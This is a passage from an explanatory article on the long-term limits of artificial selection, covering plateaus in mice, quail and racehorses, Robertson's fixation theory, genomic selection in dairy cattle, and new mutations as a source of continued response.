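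To test the idea, the researchers simulated the experiment 200 times, with four selected and four control lines over 61 generations. In half of the simulations, each mouse had a partly inherited ceiling on how far it could run, and in the other half there was no ceiling. The selected lines levelled off clearly only when there was a ceiling, although their progress also slowed without one as heritability fell.

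The researchers set the ceiling to take effect at about 16,000 revolutions a day, where the real mice plateaued, so those runs were almost certain to plateau too. The runs without a ceiling are more informative, and suggest that lines of this size would lose variation too gradually to stop responding within 25 generations. That result depends on the researchers' assumption of about 2,100 independent genes with no interactions between them. With far fewer genes, variation could run out sooner. Roberts had estimated that twenty or fewer genes were behind the response in his mice, though he warned that his method tended to underestimate the number.

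The simulations did not reproduce the genetic turnover. About a third of the simulated genes that differed between selected and control lines at generation 22 still differed at generation 61, whether or not the simulation included a ceiling. Adding realistic measurement error to the runs with a ceiling reduced this to 23%, but in the real mice it was 9%. The simulations also predicted that more differences would be detectable at generation 61, but there were far fewer. Hillis and colleagues suspect that epistasis, which the simulations left out, is part of the explanation. A physical constraint remains a plausible cause of the plateau, but nobody has identified one.

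### Quail on a poor diet

In quail, the constraint was easier to find. Groen Kennisnet describes a line selected for four-week weight, labelled T, that stalled at around generation 25 until it got better feed. Hill describes an experiment in which Marks selected two lines of quail for the same trait on two diets, with one line also labelled T. He reports that both lines responded for 97 generations, almost linearly after the first 20 or so.

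The two accounts very probably describe the same birds, since the species, trait, design and label all match, though neither confirms it. Both descriptions can also be right, because Hill was summarising all 97 generations, and a pause around generation 25 would take up only a small part of that record. If so, the apparent selection limit was a pause in one of the longest responses on record.

Poor feed limits growth, so birds with genes for rapid growth weigh little more than the rest, and the breeder can't pick them out. Nitrogen fertilizer apparently removed a similar obstacle in the Illinois high-protein maize.

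A poor environment does not always reduce the response to selection, however. Two of the Edinburgh lines came from the same founders, but breeders selected CRL on restricted food for its first fourteen generations and CFL on a full diet. On normal food, CRL reached 32 g and CFL only 29 g. With a single line on each diet, chance could easily explain the difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that the most generous conditions give the highest limit.

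### Racehorses and greyhounds

Whether racing animals have reached a true limit is disputed. Breeders have selected Thoroughbreds for speed for over two centuries, but winning times in the Kentucky Derby have changed little since about 1950, and the record dates from 1973. Winning times in the English Greyhound Derby show a similar pattern. Trotting horses' times over a fixed distance, by contrast, fell by about 5% in the twenty years from 1976, and there is evidence that the change was genetic.

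The flat times are puzzling because racing ability appeared to be highly heritable. A 1988 analysis of Thoroughbred pedigrees estimated the heritability of Timeform ratings, which handicappers use to compare horses, at almost 50%. It also found intense selection and predicted substantial genetic improvement, which the race times did not show. This estimate of heritability may be too high, since the sons of famous stallions tend to go to the best trainers. Hill also cites a later finding that the offspring of stallions with higher stud fees did not earn more.

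Hill considered four explanations and wasn't satisfied with any of them.

- Breeders may not really be selecting for speed. But successful racehorses are prized as sires and get the best mates.
- Thoroughbreds descend from few founders, so they may lack variation. But two centuries of mutation should have supplied more.
- Horses may have reached a physiological limit. But cheetahs run faster, and genes determine physiology, so selection ought to be able to move such a limit.
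- New mutations may all make horses slower. This was Hill's favourite, though he called it weak because it amounts to saying that nothing better is possible. He added that breeders who reject odd-looking horses might discard a faster one before it ever raced.

Later work suggests that the puzzle came partly from limited data. *Racehorses are getting faster* (Patrick Sharman and Alastair Wilson, 2015) used a much larger set of British race times, including sprints as well as longer races, and adjusted for conditions such as the softness of the ground. It found that racehorses as a whole were still getting faster, mainly in sprints, although elite horses' speeds over middle and long distances seemed to be levelling off. Earlier studies had used only the winning times of a few elite races over those distances, where improvement was slowest.

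In 2023 Sharman and Wilson used pedigrees to test whether the improvement was genetic. They estimated the heritability of speed at about 0.12 in sprints and middle-distance races and 0.07 in long ones, far below the earlier figure for ratings. Predicted breeding values still rose slowly among horses born between 1995 and 2012. Low heritability and long generations would make progress slow in any case, and selection for speed may also be weaker than people had assumed. Hill's first explanation therefore seems more plausible than he thought. There is less evidence for greyhounds. Their Derby changed distance between 1975 and 1984 and then moved to another track, so its winning times are a poor measure of genetic change.

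### How common are plateaus?

Careau and colleagues write that selection experiments commonly reach limits, and Hiramatsu and colleagues agree, but neither group counts how many do. A fair count would be difficult because the experiments on record differ in length and size and are not a random sample.

Short experiments make plateaus look rare. In *Replicated selection for body weight in mice*, Falconer (1973) selected six lines of mice for large size and six for small, and on average both groups responded linearly for ten generations. This provides almost no evidence about limits, because the Edinburgh lines took 11 to 28 generations to stop responding and the running mice took 17 to 25. Time is a bigger obstacle in larger species, since 25 generations take six or seven years in mice but would take a century or more in cattle.

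A small population can make the response stop sooner. Laboratories can rarely afford more than a few dozen parents per line, and such lines lose useful variation faster than a commercial herd or flock would. Careau and colleagues cite experiments on large populations of fruit flies as an exception to the usual pattern of reaching a limit. Population size is not decisive, however, since the Illinois high strains kept responding for a century with a population size of about 22 or less.

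The choice of lines to study also biases the evidence. Roberts examined his seven lines because they had apparently stopped responding, so finding plateaus in all seven doesn't show how common plateaus are. The century-long experiments probably overrepresent lines that keep responding, since it is easier to keep paying for a line that is still improving. The running mice are unusual because selection has continued, with a few interruptions, to generation 100, long after the response stopped.

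The direction of selection also matters. The Illinois low-oil strain stopped responding because it had almost no oil left to lose. Counting such lines would make plateaus seem more common than they are in traits with room to increase.

Even with complete records, a flat curve would not be enough to identify a limit. The curve looks much the same whether a line has run out of variation, as the 32 g mice had, or lacks good feed, as the quail did. Genes can also keep changing while the curve is flat, as they did in the running mice. Without an unselected control, a flat curve can't even show that genetic progress has stopped, because worsening conditions could be cancelling it out.

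Often the flat stretch is also too short to show that the response has stopped. In one of the running lines, the realized heritability clearly fell, from 0.26 before the plateau to about zero afterwards, with a standard error of 0.05. In the line that levelled off last, it fell from 0.14 to 0.10, but the second estimate had a standard error of 0.22. Careau and colleagues had only six generations of data after that line's apparent limit, and a linear model fitted its whole record about as well as one with a plateau. From this line alone, they would have had little reason to report a limit.

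## How far can selection go on the variation it starts with?

The Illinois high-oil maize moved much further from its founders than the Edinburgh mice did, perhaps partly because the two populations differed in standing variation, the genetic variation already present when selection begins. Even with no new mutations, a population can move far outside its original range because selection brings together combinations of genes that no individual had at the start.

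### The best possible combination

Suppose n genes affect a trait, each with a better and a worse version that are equally common. Let a be the difference in the trait between an individual with two better copies of a gene and one with two worse copies, and suppose an individual with one of each falls halfway between. The average individual has one better and one worse copy of each gene, so replacing its n worse copies would raise the trait by a/2 each, or na/2.

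The spread among individuals is much smaller. At each gene, a quarter of individuals are a/2 above the average, a quarter are a/2 below it and half are at the average, which gives a variance of a²/8. The additive genetic variance (V_A) is the sum over all the genes, na²/8, and its square root is the genetic standard deviation, σ_A. The distance from the average to the best combination, measured in genetic standard deviations, is therefore

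(na/2) / √(na²/8) = √(2n)

The best combination is 14 standard deviations above the starting average with 100 genes and 45 with 1,000. The distance grows in proportion to the number of genes, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, because most individuals have better versions of some genes and worse versions of others. With 100 genes, the chance that a random individual has the best combination is about one in 10⁶⁰. Selection can still reach it, since each round makes the better versions more common and reproduction then brings more of them together.

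The distances are shorter when measured in phenotypic standard deviations (σ), because σ also includes variation from the environment. With a heritability (h²) of 0.4, the best combination of 100 genes is about 9σ above the average, and the best combination of 1,000 genes is about 28σ above it.

Real genes differ in the size of their effects. *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population* (Hill and Rasbash, 1986) allows for this by replacing n with an effective number of genes, which is lower when a few genes have much larger effects than the rest. In one example, there are 200 genes, many with small effects and a few with large ones, and the effective number is 100. With a heritability of 0.36, the limit is then about 8σ. Hill and Rasbash thought effective numbers above 400 unlikely. At or below that number, the best combination would be at most 28 genetic standard deviations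 above the average if all the versions started out equally common.

Selection can go further when the better versions of the genes are uncommon, because the average individual then has few of them. If each has a starting frequency q, the same calculation gives a distance of √(2n(1 − q)/q) genetic standard deviations. For 100 genes at a frequency of 10%, this is 42 standard deviations, three times as far as at 50%. But a small population can easily lose uncommon versions before selection has made them common.

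### What a small population can keep

A line can reach the best combination only by fixing the better version of every gene. In a finite population, chance sometimes fixes the worse version instead. Robertson (1960) calculated how often this should happen and how far a line should get as a result in *A theory of limits in artificial selection*.

He began with the advantage that selection gives to a single gene. Let s be the proportion by which individuals with two better copies outdo those with two worse copies in becoming parents. For a gene with a small effect, J. B. S. Haldane had shown that

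s = ia/σ

where i is the selection intensity. Two better copies raise an individual by a/σ standard deviations, and each standard deviation raises its chance of selection by roughly i times the average chance. With a/σ = 0.2 and i = 1.4, which corresponds to keeping the best 20%, s is 0.28.

Selection raises the frequency of the better version by about ½sq(1 − q) a generation. Chance also moves the frequency up or down, with a variance of q(1 − q)/2N, where N is the effective population size. Motoo Kimura had already worked out the probability that the better version eventually becomes fixed under these two influences:

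u = (1 − e^(−2Nsq)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

The table applies this formula to genes with larger and smaller effects, all with i = 1.4.

| Effect of the gene (a/σ) | Starting frequency | Chance of fixation, N = 20 | Chance of fixation, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | above 99% | above 99% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 67% | above 99% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 80% | above 99% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 26% | 75% |

Without selection, the chance of fixation would equal the starting frequency. In a line of 20, selection barely raises that chance for a version of a gene that has a small effect and starts at 10%, but the line almost never loses a common version with a larger effect. By Robertson's rule of thumb, a line should achieve more than 70% of the possible change in the gene's frequency if Nsq is above 1, and more than 93% if it is above 2.

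Because s is proportional to i, the expected limit for a given starting population depends on N and i only through their product. Breeders can change N much more than i, which is between about 1 and 2 in most efficient programmes.

How much a larger population helps depends on the starting frequencies. Hill and Rasbash found that when all the better versions start at 50%, a moderately large population fixes nearly all of them, so a larger one gains almost nothing. When many versions start out rare, as expected after a long period of mutation without selection, each further doubling of N still raised the limit by roughly 10%. They thought their model would exaggerate this benefit for populations that had already been through selection or a bottleneck, since these would have lost many rare versions.

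### Total advance and half-life

If selection on each gene is weak, the theory gives a simple estimate of the total advance. Chance removes an average of 1/(2N) of the remaining variation each generation. When selection itself uses up little variation, the response falls by the same fraction each time. If R is the response in the first generation, the total is

R × [1 + (1 − 1/2N) + (1 − 1/2N)² + …] = 2N × R

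A line with an N of 20 should therefore advance 40 times as far in total as it did in its first generation.

The response would reach half its limit when (1 − 1/2N)^t = ½, after about 1.4N generations. Stronger selection shortens this half-life because it fixes useful versions of genes before chance removes them. In Hill and Rasbash's calculations for genes starting at 50%, strong selection cut the half-life to about 0.2N generations, which is ten generations when N is 50.

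The 2N rule can badly overestimate the limit when few genes affect the trait. In the earlier worked example, keeping the best 20% gave a first response of 5.6 units, so with an N of 20 the rule gives a total response of 224 units. But if the trait depends on 100 genes with equal effects, each with its favorable variant at a frequency of 50%, the best combination is only 89 units above the average. Selection on each gene is then too strong for the rule to apply. With 1,000 such genes, the best combination is 283 units above the average, and the full fixation formula gives an expected limit of 187 units.

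Rare versions of a gene can make the total response larger than 2N times the first response, because they contribute little variation at first and more as their frequency approaches 50%. For very rare versions under fairly strong selection, the total approaches 4N times the first response. It can be higher still for recessive versions, which affect the trait only in individuals with two copies. If a recessive version starts at a frequency of 10%, the weak-selection formula gives a total of about 7N times the first response.

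Robertson suggested using the half-life to diagnose why a line has stopped responding to selection. A half-life well below N generations is a sign that the line has fixed most of its desirable gene versions. The Edinburgh mice had an N of between 14.5 and 19.5, so chance alone would have taken 20 to 27 generations to get them halfway to their limits. The five lines with complete records reached their limits in 11 to 26 generations, and must have been halfway well before that. By this test, selection had used up much of the lines' usable variation.

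In that case, Robertson saw little point in crossing lines from the same starting population, because they would mostly have fixed the same versions of genes. But Roberts made a good deal of progress by crossing his large lines. Those lines did not all have the same founders, so some could carry useful versions that others had never had.

Crossing is more useful when chance has fixed different versions of a gene in different lines. Robertson showed that, for additive genes, crossing two small lines and then selecting with twice the original Ns gives the same expected limit as selecting with twice the Ns from the start. A breeder could therefore recover much of what the small lines had lost separately, if each useful version survived in at least one line.

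Under the same theory, replicate lines should stop at different levels if most useful versions of genes have about an even chance of fixation, because each line will fix a different set. In larger populations, where fixation is nearly certain, the limits should be close together. In Hill and Rasbash's example with 200 genes and an N of 50, the standard deviation of the limit among replicate lines is only about 0.7% of the total response.

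These results depend on Robertson's assumptions that a/σ stays constant, that genes act independently and that natural selection does not interfere. He also left out linkage between neighbouring genes. He expected the theory to be more useful for designing and interpreting experiments than for predicting their exact results.

A falling response need not imply a limit, at least in theory. Tourrette and Martin (2024), in *Singular effect of linkage on long term genetic gain*, studied a model with infinitely many genes in an infinitely large population. If the genes are inherited independently, the gain per generation settles at a constant positive value. If they lie along a chromosome, the gain per generation falls toward zero, but so slowly that the total gain has no upper bound. But a finite population without new mutations must reach a limit, because every gene eventually becomes fixed for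 one variant.

### A rough test on the Illinois maize

Robertson's estimate can be compared with a century of selection in the Illinois high-oil strain. The comparison is only an illustration, because the effective population size is approximate and the strain had not reached a limit.

The strain's inbreeding implies an N of about 22 or less. With the early gain of 2.2 g/kg per generation as the first response, the 2N rule gives a total advance of 44 × 2.2, or about 97 g/kg. The actual gain over 100 generations was 177 g/kg.

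The early gain has a standard error of 0.7, so the first response could have been high enough to close much of this gap. The continued response is harder to explain. Chance alone should have reduced the gain to about 0.35 g/kg per generation by generation 80, but the gain averaged 1.6 between generations 59 and 100.

Rare versions are one possible explanation, since the 4N bound would allow about 194 g/kg, enough to cover the observed gain. But Dudley reports that the high-oil versions started at estimated frequencies of 20% to 25%, which is not very rare. At 20%, the fixation formula gives at most about 1.15 times the 2N figure, or 111 g/kg. Only much rarer versions would bring the total close to the 4N bound, and a population this small would often lose them.

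The choice of scale makes a larger difference. The 2N rule assumes that a gene adds the same number of grams whether the kernel contains 50 or 200 g/kg of oil. If each gene instead raises oil content by a fixed percentage, the strain's early gain of about 4% per generation, compounded over 44 such steps, gives a 5.6-fold increase, to about 265 g/kg. The strain should then have reached roughly 220 g/kg by generation 100, when the expected response would be about 90% complete, and its actual oil content was 224 g/kg.

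That agreement is partly luck, and it is a weak test because the scale was chosen after the result was known. The right scale may lie between the two, since the variation among high-oil ears increased with the average, but less than proportionally. Robertson had warned that problems of scale have no fully satisfactory solution and affect estimates of a limit more than estimates of the time needed to reach it. The oil record alone therefore can't show that the strain went beyond what its founders' variation could support.

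The scale also affects how many genes the founders would have needed. An early σ of about 4 g/kg and a heritability of 0.50 imply a genetic standard deviation of about 3 g/kg, so the strain moved about 60 genetic standard deviations. If the better version of each gene started at a frequency of 20%, moving that far would take at least 460 genes of equal effect. If the effects are percentages, the distance is about 25 genetic standard deviations and 80 such genes would be enough.

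The available gene counts are closer to the lower figure. Dudley reports that an estimated 54 genetic factors separated the high-oil and low-oil strains in generation 76, and that the estimate rose to 69 by generation 90. DNA markers in crosses between these strains pointed to 51 or 54 regions that affect oil. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* gives a count of at least 50, none of which accounted for more than 2% of the difference between the strains.

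Dudley considers the marker count a probable minimum. Researchers used only five to seven plants from each strain to make the crosses, and they tend to find more genes when they test more offspring. Genes that lie close together can also be counted as one. There is evidence of this in the maize, where the crosses had less additive variance after several generations of random mating had separated neighbouring genes, as expected if selection had built up blocks of favourable gene versions.

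### Fast gain against a high limit

Robertson showed that for a fixed number of animals measured, keeping half of them as parents gives the highest limit, although stronger selection gives faster early gains. The limit depends on N × i, where N is the number of parents and i is the intensity of selection. Keeping a smaller fraction raises i but reduces N, and for a trait with a bell-shaped distribution the product is greatest when half the animals are kept.

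The table shows the drawback of stronger selection in the worked example, with 100 animals measured each generation. The values come from the fixation formula, where N is the number of animals kept and all genes have equal effects and start at a frequency of 50%.

| Animals kept | Selection intensity (i) | First response | Limit with 100 genes | Limit with 1,000 genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 89 | 229 |
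| 20 | 1.40 | 5.6 | 88 | 187 |
| 5 | 2.06 | 8.2 | 65 | 80 |

With 100 genes, keeping 20 animals gives much faster early progress than keeping 50 and reaches almost the same limit. With 1,000 genes, each gene has a smaller effect and chance matters more, so keeping 50 eventually gets noticeably further. In both cases, keeping only five gives the most progress in the first generation but the lowest limit.

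The higher limit may also take too long to reach. With 50 parents, the half-life could be as long as 70 generations, compared with seven for five parents. Robertson thought the practical aim was to make rapid early progress and still get reasonably close to the possible limit. He also suggested starting with a large population and reducing it later, once the useful versions of genes were common and so harder to lose.

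Using family records involves a similar compromise. Records from an animal's relatives make selection more accurate by adding information about its breeding value. But relatives share these records, so a breeder who relies on them tends to choose several animals from the same few families. Robertson compared plans for selecting on bristle number in fruit flies, using N × i adjusted for accuracy as a guide to the limit. Keeping the best 20 of every 100 flies on their own measurements scored 31, while keeping the best whole families scored 9 or 10. Using family records always gave up some of the final response for faster early gains, though he thought the loss could be small in a large population.

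Breeders sometimes take the opposite approach and keep one son and one daughter from every mating. This doubles the effective population size, but selection can then act only on differences within families, which make up half the additive variance. In Robertson's model, the two effects cancel, so the limit stays the same.

A population bottleneck, a sharp temporary fall in the number of parents, mainly affects rare versions of genes. A single pair of animals carries four copies of each gene. If a useful version has a frequency of 5%, there is an 81% chance that the pair doesn't carry it, compared with 6% for a version at 50%. Robertson calculated that for genes whose better versions start at 5%, one generation with a single pair leaves only 14% of the advance originally possible.

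Two more generations of single pairs remove only about half of what is left. Any version of a gene that gets through the first bottleneck then has a frequency of at least 25%, so it is much harder to lose. For the same reason, Robertson advised poultry breeders to keep more birds when storing an unselected strain than a highly selected one, in which many rare versions have already been lost or become common.

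A less severe bottleneck does much less harm. When one of the Dummerstorf fertility lines restarted from 19 pairs, those mice carried 76 copies of each gene. If they were a random sample, a gene version with a frequency of 5% had only a 2% chance of disappearing, though one at 1% had a 47% chance.

### Experiments on population size

Jones, Frankham and Barker (1968), in *The effects of population size and selection intensity*, tested Robertson's theory on fruit flies. They selected for the number of bristles on the abdomen over 50 generations, in lines with 10, 20 or 40 pairs of parents. They kept the top 10%, 20% or 40% of the flies they measured, depending on the line. They also maintained unselected controls.

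As predicted, total response generally increased with the product of population size and selection intensity. With a fixed number of parents, stronger selection produced a faster response and a larger total, since it required measuring more flies. With a fixed number of flies measured, weaker selection produced the larger total, as Robertson had predicted, but the proportion kept as parents mattered much less than the number measured.

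The researchers also reduced the population size of some lines after 16 generations without changing the selection intensity. These lines fell behind immediately and responded much less in total. Sixteen generations of selection had evidently not made the useful gene versions common enough for the lines to tolerate a lasting reduction in population size.

Other results fit the theory poorly. Replicate lines often differed in their response, particularly those with 10 or 20 pairs, and some responded in irregular waves. Jones and colleagues concluded that much of the response came from a few genes, or combinations of genes, with large effects. If so, a line's progress would depend heavily on whether it happened to keep these genes and when they became common. Robertson's theory describes averages, so it does not capture these differences between lines.

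The theory does better across many experiments. *CSHL Press' The Total Response to Selection on a Quantitative Trait*, from the online notes to an evolution textbook, compares the response after 50 generations with the response in the first generation. Robertson's formula predicts a ratio of about 29 for an N of 20 and 44 for an N of 100. The observed ratios are just below these predictions, probably because selection removes some variation in addition to what is lost by chance.

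A large population can match the theory closely for 50 generations without providing much evidence about where its response will stop. With an N of 20, the predicted response after 50 generations is already more than 70% of the final total, but with an N of 100 it is only 22%.

### Simulated genomic selection

Genomic selection now lets breeders predict a young candidate's breeding value from its DNA, before it has any trait record of its own. They first use animals or plants with both DNA and trait records to estimate how thousands of markers across the genome are associated with the trait. The method improves accuracy or saves time, but it may also use up variation faster.

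Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues (2022), in *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, compared breeding methods in a simulated livestock population over 50 generations. Each generation, they kept the best 100 males and 100 females out of 1,000 animals. At the start, 2,000 genes affected the trait. One method used only an animal's own measurement, another added records from relatives, and two used DNA, one with the animal's own measurement and one without it.

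When genes acted independently, genomic selection that included the animal's own record had an accuracy of about 0.83 in the first generation, compared with about 0.62 for selection on the animal's own record alone. It produced the fastest early gains, but its advantage shrank. After 50 generations, selection on own records alone had overtaken both selection on relatives' records and genomic selection without own records. It overtook genomic selection with own records only when the model included epistasis (interactions between genes).

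After 50 generations, selection on individuals' own measurements left about 40% of the original additive variance, and selection using relatives' records left about 25%. Genomic selection left less than 20% in the models without epistasis and about 24% in those with it. Genomic methods give little weight to rare gene versions, whose effects are hard to estimate, so they can lose versions that would have become useful later.

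Genomic selection still did better in the long run than selection based on relatives' records. When both methods also used the animal's own measurement, genomic selection's total gain was 8 to 9% higher after 50 generations, and more of the genes still varied. Its effect on long-term gain therefore depends on which method it replaces.

Müller, Schopp and Melchinger (2018), in *Selection on Expected Maximum Haploid Breeding Values Can Increase Genetic Gain*, simulated much smaller breeding populations, with 50 candidates in each cycle. When they kept only one plant, which had to fertilize itself, progress was very fast at first but reached a low limit after about ten cycles. When they kept ten plants, progress was slower at first but continued throughout the 50 cycles.

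The researchers also tried giving extra weight to rare favourable versions of genes. With ten parents and genes whose effects simply add up, this method fell behind ordinary genomic selection at first, overtook it after 25 cycles and finished about 20% ahead. It finished about 5% behind with one parent and about 13.5% behind with three. When one version of each gene completely masked the other, the advantage with ten parents nearly disappeared.

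Another method was to judge each candidate by the best offspring it was likely to produce instead of the average. Gains were only slightly slower at first, moved ahead after about five cycles and finished 6 to 17% ahead when gene effects were additive. The conflict between early and final gain can be quite mild if breeders choose parents with later generations in mind. However, these simulations assumed that breeders knew every gene's effect exactly, and real estimates contain errors.

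### Genomic selection in dairy cattle

Before genomic selection, dairy breeders waited for a bull's daughters to produce milk before deciding whether to use him widely, which was accurate but slow. According to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, the first official genomic evaluations for American Holsteins and Jerseys appeared in January 2009. Within a few years, most breedings were to bulls that had only genomic evaluations.

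The generation interval soon fell. *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits* gives figures for American Holsteins before genomic selection and five years after its introduction:

| Parents | Before | Five years after |
|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | about 7 years | about 3 years |
| Fathers of cows | about 7 years | about 5 years |
| Mothers of bulls | about 4 years | about 3 years |
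| Mothers of cows | about 4 years | about 3.6 years |

*Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds* reports an even lower figure for nine years after the American change, when the interval for fathers had fallen from seven years to less than two and a half. It also reports that genetic progress had doubled, with the largest improvements in traits of low heritability. For such traits, an animal's own record is a poor guide to its genes, so information from DNA adds more.

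Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, compared bulls of three French breeds before and after genomic selection. Annual gain rose in all three, but by less than the shorter generations alone would have produced. Dividing the new rate of annual gain by the factor by which the interval fell gives the change in gain per generation:

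| Breed | Increase in annual gain | Interval divided by | Implied change in gain per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 50% | 1.7 | −12% |
| Normande | 71% | 1.9 | −10% |
| Holstein | 33% | 2.0 | −33% |

Halving the interval would double the annual gain if nothing else changed. One likely reason it did not is that genomic predictions for young bulls are less accurate than evaluations based on many daughters. Changes in selection intensity or in the traits breeders wanted could also have contributed. Annual gain still rose, because having many more generations more than made up for the smaller gain in each.

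Shorter generations can also use up variation faster. If a population loses the same share of its variation each generation, halving the generation interval doubles the loss per year. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* found that average inbreeding among North American Holsteins with DNA records rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016. With a generation interval of three years, they lost about 2% of their remaining variation per generation, which corresponds to an effective population size of roughly 25. This estimate is rough because it uses two rounded figures only five years apart, but it is close to the figure for the Illinois maize, even though the Holstein population contains millions of animals.

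## Can new mutations keep the response going?

Robertson's limit applies to the variation a line starts with, but mutation keeps adding more. A human newborn carries about 70 new mutations, according to *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*. Few of them affect any particular trait, and one generation's mutations add so little variation that breeders usually ignored them. In *Predictions of response to artificial selection from new mutations*, Hill (1982) calculated their contribution under long-term selection.

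### Hill's long-run rate

The mutational variance, V_M, is the additive genetic variance that mutation adds each generation. Since h² is V_A/σ² and S is iσ, the breeder's equation becomes R = iV_A/σ. One generation's mutations therefore add iV_M/σ to the next response. By the 2N rule, variation from genes of small effect eventually yields 2N times its first response, so these mutations move the average by 2NiV_M/σ in total.

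New mutations arrive every generation. In the long run, each generation's response combines the first step from the newest mutations, the second step from those a generation older, and so on. These steps add up to the whole contribution of one generation's mutations, so the population advances by

R = 2NiV_M/σ

per generation. The variance leads to the same result. Chance removes a fraction 1/(2N) of V_A each generation and mutation adds V_M, so the two balance when V_A = 2NV_M. If V_M is 0.001σ², a population with an N of 200 would settle at a V_A of 0.4σ², which matches the starting heritability in the earlier worked example.

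The rule also holds for larger mutations if they are equally likely to raise or lower the trait. Selection eliminates those that lower it, and a mutation that raises it by an amount *a* fixes with probability of about *ia*/σ. If only a tenth of V_M came from mutations in the desired direction, the long-run rate would be a fifth as high.

With N = 60, i = 1 and V_M = 0.001σ², the long-run rate is 0.12σ per generation. A line with a heritability of 0.4 would initially respond at 0.4σ per generation under the same selection intensity, so mutation could sustain 30% of that initial rate.

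### The delay

A new mutation begins as a single copy and contributes little to the response until it becomes more common. For mutations of small effect, Hill's formula for the total response after t generations is

(2NiV_M/σ) × [t − 2N(1 − e^(−t/2N))]

The table applies it with i = 1 and V_M = 0.001σ².

| N | Long-run rate per generation | Total after 20 generations | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
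| 20 | 0.04σ | 0.17σ | 2.5σ | 18σ |
| 60 | 0.12σ | 0.19σ | 3.9σ | 46σ |
| 500 | 1σ | 0.20σ | 4.8σ | 107σ |

After 20 generations, mutation has contributed almost nothing at any population size. After 100 generations, the largest population has gained less than twice as much from mutation as the smallest, although its long-run rate is 25 times as high. A population with an N of 60 takes 83 generations to reach half its long-run rate, and one with an N of 500 takes nearly 700.

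Mutations of large effect spread faster, so they produce more response in the early generations. They also make progress erratic, because it depends on when a few rare mutations appear and whether they survive. Hill and Rasbash (1986), in *Models of long-term artificial selection in finite population with recurrent mutation*, found that when mutations have large effects, they account for almost all the later differences between replicate lines. Recessive mutations contribute less and later, since selection can't act on them until some individuals carry two copies.

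Hill did not expect the long-run rate to rise in proportion to N indefinitely. A very large population takes so long to reach its long-run rate that the figure loses its practical meaning. The same mutations also begin to recur, and the population is more likely to have used the helpful ones already. The model assumes that no gene has more than two versions in the population at once, which becomes less plausible as the population grows. It also assumes that the supply of useful mutations stays the same as the trait changes, and that natural selection doesn't act against the breeder's selection, which can be false when mutations have harmful side effects.

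In a long experiment on fruit flies, Yoo selected for bristle number with 50 pairs of parents. Between generations 50 and 80, the response was nearly linear at about 0.3 bristles per generation, close to the 0.4 that Hill's formula predicted. Some lines appeared to stop responding at around generation 80. The match is encouraging but not decisive, because the flies' starting variation may still have contributed to the response, and in some lines variability increased with the average bristle number.

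### Selection from inbred lines

The clearest evidence comes from populations that begin with almost no genetic variation. After many generations of mating brothers with sisters, the animals in a line are nearly identical genetically, so any lasting response to selection has to come from new mutations.

Keightley (1998, *Genetic basis of response to 50 generations of selection on body weight*) selected mice from a long-established inbred strain for high and low weight. After 50 generations, the two lines differed by about three phenotypic standard deviations. Mutation raised heritability by 0.23 to 0.57 percentage points per generation, depending on the genetic model. About two-thirds of the response was upward. It came in bursts, as expected from a few mutations with large effects. A cross between the high line and unselected controls suggested two major genes and perhaps a minor one.

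Hill notes that the lines differed by only about 20% of average weight, far less than selection achieves in mice that start with ordinary variation. The experiment was also very small, and by his theory the long-run response should increase with population size.

Inbred flies also responded to selection. Mather and Wigan selected for bristle number in a line that had been through 78 generations of brother–sister mating, using only three pairs of parents at a time. Over 53 generations, they got large responses with sudden jumps. Hollingdale and Barker used 100 pairs but stopped after 20 generations, when their flies had gained only 0.27 bristles. The delay formula gives a gain of 0.28 bristles if V_M is about a thousandth of the variance.

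### How much variation does mutation supply?

Lynch (1988), in *The rate of polygenic mutation*, collected estimates of V_M for several species. Some came from selection on inbred lines, and others from splitting an inbred line into sublines and breeding them separately without selection. The variance between sublines grows by 2V_M per generation, so their differences after a known time give an estimate of V_M. Lynch expressed each estimate as a share of the environmental variance, which makes up nearly all the variation in an inbred line.

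| Species and trait | V_M as a share of environmental variance |
|---|---|
| Fruit flies, bristle number | 0.17% |
| Fruit flies, viability | 0.0025% |
| Water fleas, life-history traits | 0.17% |
| Flour beetles, pupal weight | 0.91% |
| Mice, skull measurements | 0.46% |
| Mice, lower jaw | 2.3% |
| Mice, length of a foreleg bone | 3.1% |
| Maize, nine traits | 0.78% |
| Barley, biomass and grain yield | 0.01% |

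Apart from those for viability, almost all the estimates lie between 0.01% and 5%. Lynch thought this variation called into question the common assumption of 0.1% for every trait and species. Since the long-run response is proportional to V_M, an estimate for fly bristles is a poor guide to how fast mutation could change a mouse or a maize plant.

Individual estimates are also uncertain. When researchers compare only two sublines, the standard error is about as large as the estimate. Two inbred lines of flour beetles gave quite different estimates, 0% and 0.28% in one and between 1% and 1.8% in the other.

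### Raising the mutation rate with X-rays

The Edinburgh mice that Roberts irradiated gained little, although more mutations should have helped if a shortage of them was limiting progress. He gave the males a single dose of 600 roentgens of X-rays, which he expected to raise the mutation frequency in their sperm perhaps fifteenfold. He couldn't treat the females, because as little as 50 roentgens destroys all of a mouse's early egg cells. For nine generations, the irradiated males' descendants stayed at the old limit of 32 g.

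A rough calculation suggests why the effect was so small. If V_M is normally 0.1% of the phenotypic variance, a fifteenfold increase in the fathers alone would add about 0.8%. A heritability that low gives a breeder very little to select on. Roberts later thought that treating the mice only once had probably been a mistake.

Experiments with higher doses gave mixed results. Clayton and Robertson exposed inbred flies to 1,800 roentgens every generation and got small but consistent responses. They calculated that raising an inbred line's variation to that of an ordinary population would take 500,000 roentgens, or nearly 280 generations of treatment. They also irradiated seven lines that had already reached a plateau, and three responded significantly more than untreated controls. In chickens, a total of 8,000 roentgens over seven generations had not increased egg number after six more generations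 of selection. Only Scossiroli, who gave flies 3,000 roentgens per generation, obtained very large gains, in lines that had stopped responding to selection for more bristles.

Hill thought most of these experiments too short to settle the question, since they lasted 20 generations or fewer. Even with more mutations, each new one has to spread before it contributes much. X-rays may also produce many harmful mutations along with useful ones, so a higher mutation rate doesn't necessarily mean more improvements.

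### What fuelled the Illinois response?

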